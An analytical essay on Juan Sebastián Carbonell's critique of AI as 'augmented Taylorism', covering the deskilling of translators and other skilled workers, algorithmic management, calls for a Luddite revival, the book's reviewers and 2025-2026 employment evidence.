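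His alternative, from the last chapter of his book, is "workers' control", meaning that workers democratically decide rules on matters such as the pace of work and impose them on management. This demand goes well beyond what the strikers at Mulhouse had asked for.

### From the first remarks on AI to "technological communism"

AI takes up only a few pages of the 2022 book. Carbonell compares it to steam power and electricity, which spread through the whole economy, and says that it may create occupations as well as destroy them. The car, for example, put carters out of work but created jobs in garages and road building. He also discusses the American entrepreneur Martin Ford's forecast that AI would diagnose patients and prescribe treatment, while a new, cheaper kind of practitioner would examine patients and pass the information to the system. Carbonell uses this to argue that jobs would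 change without disappearing. But the new practitioners would need less training than doctors, so the example also involves deskilling in a highly qualified profession.

One of his remarks about AI is now out of date. He wrote that AI was "still very far" from a system that could operate independently of its creator, because programmers chose its design, training method and data. By late 2026 AI agents often completed software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI wrote most of the code at the leading AI companies. People still decide what these systems are for, but the systems need far less step-by-step direction than Carbonell assumed.

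When Berthier interviewed Carbonell for the Belgian magazine *Agir par la culture* in 2024, ChatGPT had made AI the centre of the debate. Carbonell predicted that AI would not destroy jobs on a large scale and described the alarm as the latest in a long series of moral panics. He said that new technologies displace tasks but do not replace jobs. This goes further than his own evidence, since the carts at Mulhouse helped to eliminate forklift drivers' posts. A machine rarely abolishes an occupation at once because it takes over only some of the tasks, but a company can then share out the remaining tasks among fewer people.

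Carbonell expected translators to leave standardised texts to AI and concentrate on more creative work. François Jarrige (2025), in *Le travail au temps de l'IA*, reports that Carbonell's next book was much more pessimistic, with translators left to correct the machine's mistakes. In the interview, Carbonell also said that people, unlike machines, could avoid dangerous misunderstandings in translation. This is no longer generally true, because current AI models can use context to resolve many ambiguities. But they still make mistakes, so he has a good case for human checks in courts and hospitals.

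His strongest point in the interview is that AI requires human work. He cites the sociologist Antonio Casilli's research on people who earn a few cents for labelling an image or translating part of a sentence, tasks that companies need to develop and run AI systems. He also describes the anthropologist James Wright's study of care robots in Japan. Staff had to charge and move the machines, and they gave up on one designed to lift elderly people. A talking robot called Pepper needed a carer's help to keep residents company. The robots added to the carers' work partly because they worked badly, so the study is weaker evidence about machines that work well.

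Carbonell also bet that the excitement about AI would fade within a few years and that the AI bubble would burst as the dot-com bubble had in 2000. By late 2026 the bet was still undecided. Even a crash would not show that AI matters little for work, since the internet kept spreading after 2000.

Carbonell's political position had moved further since 2022. He now called for "technological communism", meaning designing other technologies as well as using existing ones differently. He took the reasoning from Braverman, who called the assembly line a "barbarous relic". The line would still fragment work and separate planning from execution if the workers owned it. Carbonell applied this to AI, which he said private companies design for profit. He argued that neither regulation nor "ethical AI" would be enough and that workers should decide which technologies they need. He gave no example of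 an AI system designed on these principles, so the idea is less concrete than his earlier proposal for public investment in automation. The idea also makes that proposal harder to carry out, because unions would first have to work out which machines would free workers and which would control them.

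## The 2025 book on artificial intelligence and its reception

Between his two books, Carbonell went back to Braverman, and in 2023 he helped bring Braverman's book back into print in French. In an essay that March, *Harry Braverman et les transformations du travail*, Carbonell (2023) noted that researchers had argued for decades over Braverman's views on deskilling and on whether technology is neutral. Both disputes are central to *Un taylorisme augmenté. Critique de l'intelligence artificielle*, a book of fewer than 200 pages that Éditions Amsterdam published in 2025. "Augmented Taylorism" is Carbonell's name for the way firms use AI to simplify, standardise and control work, including highly skilled work.

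### How AI came to look inevitable

Carbonell first retells the history of AI since the 1950s, when a conference at Dartmouth College in the United States gave the field its name. Periods of enthusiasm have since alternated with "winters", when interest and funding fell sharply. Researchers also disagreed about methods. In symbolic AI, programmers write explicit rules, while connectionist systems learn statistical patterns from large amounts of data. ChatGPT, which made AI a mass product in 2022, is a connectionist system.

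This history supports Carbonell's argument about what he calls "technological expectations". Godin (2025), who reviewed the book for the French news site Mediapart in *L'IA, une machine à dégrader le travail*, explains that the media repeat the industry's promises, which then steer funding and research in one direction, and this helps to make the promises come true. Jarrige adds that many of the entrepreneurs and experts who announce a technological revolution also gain money and career advancement from it. In Carbonell's view, a technology spreads because people who control economic resources decide that it serves their interests, not simply because it is more efficient.

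The argument explains well why so much money went into AI and so little into other things, but a strong version of it has trouble explaining the AI winters. AI researchers had made large promises before and found funders who believed them. Those expectations paid for the technology but couldn't make it work as promised, and the money went away.

### Skilled jobs with less skill in them

Carbonell then argues that AI, in the hands of companies, degrades work. He rejects two common accounts of how technology affects work. In the first, new technology raises the general level of skill by creating more highly skilled tasks. In the second, known as polarisation, the gap between skilled and unskilled jobs widens. Carbonell writes that AI "is neither a tool of qualification, nor an instrument of polarisation".

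His reason is that both accounts sort jobs by the qualifications they require. In Godin's summary, this leaves out what people produce, how they produce it and with what tools. Work that requires a degree can involve more routine and less judgement than work that requires none. The warehouse pickers in *Le futur du travail*, for example, had no formal qualification to lose but still lost know-how. Carbonell now applies the same reasoning to highly qualified workers, with translators, journalists and oncologists as his examples.

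Carbonell also reminds readers that Taylorism is older and broader than the assembly line, which Taylor never knew. He sees Taylorism as a campaign against workers' know-how, so successful that it has merged with the ordinary organisation of work. AI extends it to tasks that managers previously could not split up or standardise.

His case against polarisation is weaker than his case against a general rise in skills. Polarisation largely concerns pay and the number of jobs at each level, and these can diverge between levels even if work gets worse at all of them. The experts Pérez (2026) consulted for *The AI labor apocalypse is on hold (for now)*, an article in the newspaper *El País*, expected AI to change the nature of work more than the number of jobs, which is close to Carbonell's position. But they also warned of a growing gap between a few jobs with enormous salaries and many with miserable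 ones.

### From translator to corrector

Translation is the clearest example of what Carbonell means. A translator who starts from the original text decides how each sentence should sound, which ambiguities to keep and how to solve the problems the author created. In the new arrangement, software first produces a full draft, and the translator receives it with the original and has to find and fix its errors and approximations.

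The draft shapes the translator's thinking, because every sentence is already worded. It also makes experience less useful, since the translator no longer builds up solutions by trial and error. According to Godin, translators have to follow the tool's pace and requirements. Jarrige says the work becomes more tedious and less secure. Carbonell calls the result "a loss of control over the creative gesture" and finds the same loss among journalists, whom AI turns into checkers of text.

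The case closely fits Braverman's account of Taylorism. AI developers gather know-how by training their models on a huge amount of human writing, including translations. The machine then makes most of the choices the translator used to make, leaving the translator with a narrower task defined by someone else. Carbonell calls this process "machinic dispossession". He argues that automation tends to turn workers into "appendages" of the machine, the reverse of the relief from dull tasks that employers and software companies often promise.

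But the translator's case is stronger evidence of lost control than of lost skill. A fluent draft can hide a serious mistake, which a corrector who doesn't know both languages well will miss. If clients still need experienced translators to catch such mistakes, the job has become duller but still requires skill. Braverman's theory also predicts that employers will fill the simplified job with less qualified, lower-paid people. Showing that this has happened would require evidence of who now does the correcting and what they earn.

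The mechanism also depends on the machine being able to write the draft while still making enough mistakes to need a corrector. As models make fewer mistakes, clients may check only a sample of the text or stop checking. Translators would then face being replaced, which Carbonell treats as the lesser danger.

Carbonell's argument that a high qualification does not protect a profession is harder to apply to oncologists, who have much more power over their work than most translators. A hospital can use software to standardise part of a diagnosis or treatment plan, which would fit the argument. But a doctor who remains responsible for the patient has good reason to override the software, and usually has the authority to do so. How far AI degrades such a job probably depends on whether the hospital lets doctors override it and how much time it gives them to do so.

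### The people behind the machine and the managers above it

Carbonell also argues that generative AI depends heavily on human labour. Besides the low-paid data labellers he discussed in 2024, it relies on artists, writers, journalists and scientists, whose work developers take to train their models even when copyright protects it. Other people later have to feed the system information and correct its output. Godin concludes that AI does not reduce the need for labour at all.

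That goes too far. AI needs human work, but it may not need much of it, and the people who do it may have no bargaining power. A novelist whose books are already in the training data can't withhold them. A company may also need many people to build a system and far fewer to run it.

Carbonell's argument also covers "algorithmic management", in which software helps to allocate work, measure performance and decide on rewards or dismissals. In his analysis, it depends on the company knowing much more than the worker about how the system reaches its results. Managers can then present a demand as objective and avoid responsibility for it. Workers at Mulhouse could at least see from the clock that the team leader had announced the extra ten minutes too late, whereas a score is much harder to dispute without knowing how the software calculated it.

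Carbonell uses the term augmented Taylorism for both algorithmic management and machine translation, but the two can occur separately. A freelance translator may lose control over the text without software rating her performance. A delivery company may use an algorithm to manage its drivers without changing how they drive. The shared term helps show who gains power in both cases, but it is less useful for deciding what to do, because a right to inspect performance scores would not let the translator write the first draft herself again.

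### The call for a Luddite revival

In his conclusion, "Pour le renouveau luddite" ("For a Luddite revival"), Carbonell calls for workers to regain democratic control over production, the organisation of work and innovation. Godin stresses that Carbonell regards Luddism as "a means of influencing technological change at work", not hatred of progress. If powerful people chose the present form of AI, others can reject it and invent alternatives.

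This is a change of emphasis from *Le futur du travail* (2022), in which Carbonell defended the historical Luddites but mainly wanted unions to demand automation on their own terms. He now argues for contesting the technology itself, which is consistent with the "technological communism" of 2024. If a machine's design reflects the owner's wish for control, a better agreement about its use may not be enough.

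His idea of degradation also changed. In 2022 he told Broder that companies used technology to worsen conditions, hold down wages and make working hours more flexible, which were the subjects of the agreements he had studied at PSA. In 2025 he was more concerned with the content of work and who makes the creative decisions. *Le futur du travail* also accepted that machines could deskill some workers and reskill others, whereas the new book's verdict on AI is much more uniform.

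It is hard to find people who are in a position to refuse. In November 2016, four assembly workers at Mulhouse could stop the line by walking out. When a freelance translator turns down a machine draft, the work continues because the agency can send it to someone else. Translators would need a union, a professional boycott or a law to have the same effect, and each of these takes more organisation than a walkout.

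### Reviewers and an opponent of Luddism

Jarrige, a historian who has written at length about machine-breaking, agrees with Carbonell's thesis. He values Carbonell's attention to actual work, which he finds missing from books by philosophers and by economists who concentrate on employment figures. He mainly regrets that Carbonell did not look more closely at current resistance in offices, factories, schools and unions. He mentions an open letter by academics in the Netherlands against the uncritical adoption of AI in universities, and French associations that called for refusing AI ahead of municipal elections. He also wanted to read more about the people who promote AI inside organisations.

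This criticism affects the book's argument as well as its coverage. At Mulhouse, Carbonell had shown how workers timed the line, withheld ten minutes or kept a forbidden coffee machine, and how much this changed. Without similar research on AI, it is hard to know what managers want from the technology and what they get.

Godin is equally favourable and more interested in the politics. He thinks social movements have focused too narrowly on purchasing power and jobs, and that opposition to AI could widen the struggle to include capital's daily power over work. He compares Carbonell to the Japanese philosopher Kōhei Saitō, who argues that a socialist society would have to abandon some technologies. Neither reviewer does much to challenge the claim that AI degrades skilled work in general.

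The sociologist Franck Cochoy takes the opposite side on Luddism in *Pour l'antiluddisme*, an essay published in the online review *AOC* in June 2025. It appeared before the reviews of Carbonell's book, so it is part of the wider debate and not a reply to him. According to Jarrige, Cochoy urges people to welcome AI and compares some criticism of it to a human-centred prejudice close to racism. Jarrige finds this strange and abstract. In an open letter to Cochoy, *Les êtres humains sont-ils des machines comme les autres ?*, the essayist Bonanni (2025) accuses the social sciences of marketing AI.

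Both of these accounts are hostile to Cochoy, but his argument as they describe it hardly affects Carbonell's. Someone can accept that AI is intelligent, and even that people underrate it, and still object when an employer uses it to take decisions away from staff, since a more capable system would let the employer take away more of them.

The debate has continued on the left. In January 2026, Socialter's *La gauche face à l'IA* said that the left had historically swung between blissful enthusiasm for technology and fierce hostility towards it, and that several recent books were attempts to find another way to criticise technology.

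### Old objections to the deskilling thesis

Carbonell knows the main objections to Braverman, which he helped to summarise. A 2024 study day on Braverman at Université Paris-Dauphine led to an issue of the journal *Socio-économie du travail* on the degradation of work in the twenty-first century. Carbonell wrote the introduction with three colleagues, including Marion Beauvalet, who had reviewed his previous book. *Contretemps* published an extract in September 2026.

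In that extract, *Penser la dégradation du travail avec Harry Braverman*, Beauvalet, Carbonell and colleagues (2026) explain how labour process theory, the field that grew out of Braverman's book, moved away from him. The first studies mostly followed his ideas on Taylorism and deskilling. From the late 1970s, Andrew Friedman, Richard Edwards, Michael Burawoy and others studied the many ways employers control work. They found that Taylorism was only one strategy and that some workers gained skills. They also found that workers' resistance shapes the control managers adopt, and that institutions and economic conditions matter too.

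Friedman's work is especially relevant to AI. He observed that employers sometimes give workers "responsible autonomy", or freedom in how they do the job in exchange for loyalty to the firm's aims. This makes sense when the work is hard to specify and mistakes are expensive. A company might therefore use AI to script its call centre's work and give the same technology to its engineers as a tool they control.

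Carbonell partly answers Friedman's objection by limiting his claim to AI "in the hands of companies". But the objection concerns differences between companies, and within them, under the same capitalist ownership. One way to test the thesis would be to compare translators who choose their own AI tools with translators whose agency imposes a machine draft. If both groups lost the same skills and interest in the work, the technology itself would be the likelier cause. If only the second group did, the cause would be the employer's control over the tool, as Carbonell maintains.

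### Jobs and working conditions in 2025 and 2026

American employment figures from 2025 fit Carbonell's rejection of the end-of-work thesis better than they fit his account of deskilling. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (August 2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most AI-exposed occupations had fallen by 13 per cent relative to less exposed ones since generative AI came into wide use. Employment of more experienced workers in the same occupations had stayed stable or grown.

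In these figures, the damage is concentrated among people at the start of their careers, which is a problem for a strict reading of Braverman. If AI made skilled jobs simple enough for anyone, companies should prefer beginners, who are cheaper. The figures suggest instead that AI may be taking over the tasks beginners used to do, while experienced staff remain to direct and check it. That would be substitution at the bottom of the profession, but it could still lead to deskilling later, since people who never get a first job can't acquire the experience needed to check a machine.

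Other explanations are possible, since an occupation can be exposed to AI without using it, and other changes in demand may have hit the same occupations.

Headcounts don't measure whether the remaining jobs have become worse, and the evidence on that is thinner. *La IA y la paradoja de la eficiencia* (Toro, 2026) reports research suggesting that AI can bring more intense working days, constant connection and exhaustion. *La paradoja del "botsitting"* (Andrés, 2026) uses the word "botsitting" for a tiring new task that AI creates for the people it was supposed to relieve. Correcting machine translations is a similar task. Exhaustion is a sign that work has intensified, but it can come from a job becoming more demanding as well as more monotonous.

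The American journalist Brian Merchant comes closer to Carbonell's full thesis. In *A Luddite's Guide to the AI Economy*, a podcast by Bateman and Merchant (2026), he draws on interviews with hundreds of workers whose jobs AI had disrupted, and concludes that bosses are using the technology as leverage to deskill and destabilise them. The interviews are good evidence that this happens, but they cannot show how often, because he did not seek out people whose work had improved or stayed the same.

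### Warnings from the AI companies

By September 2026 Carbonell was teaching at the Université de technologie de Compiègne. That month Radio France Internationale asked him about AI companies' calls to slow the development of their own technology. In the article, which the Dominican news site Acento republished as *Medioambiente, proletarización*, he said that this was not the first wave of media attention to the powers and dangers of AI. He pointed out that the companies were announcing existential risks while investing vast sums in new data centres.

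Carbonell objects that the companies issuing such warnings also reserve for themselves the job of controlling or regulating the technology. He considers this a problem of democracy, because it leaves open who decides about AI and what it is really for. He also thinks attention to some dangers distracts from others, including those to workers and the environment. This extends the book's argument about expectations, since a frightening promise can attract as much attention and money as a hopeful one. The sociologist Manuel Castells made a similar point to Pérez a few weeks later. He called the fear of AI legitimate but found it suspicious that companies were spreading it in the documents for their stock market flotations.

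Carbonell and Castells give good reasons to ask who benefits from a warning about AI, but a company can profit from describing a real danger, so those reasons do not show that the warning is false. A serious risk from AI also does not make its effects on work less important. If anything, it strengthens Carbonell's case that people outside the companies should have a say in how AI develops.
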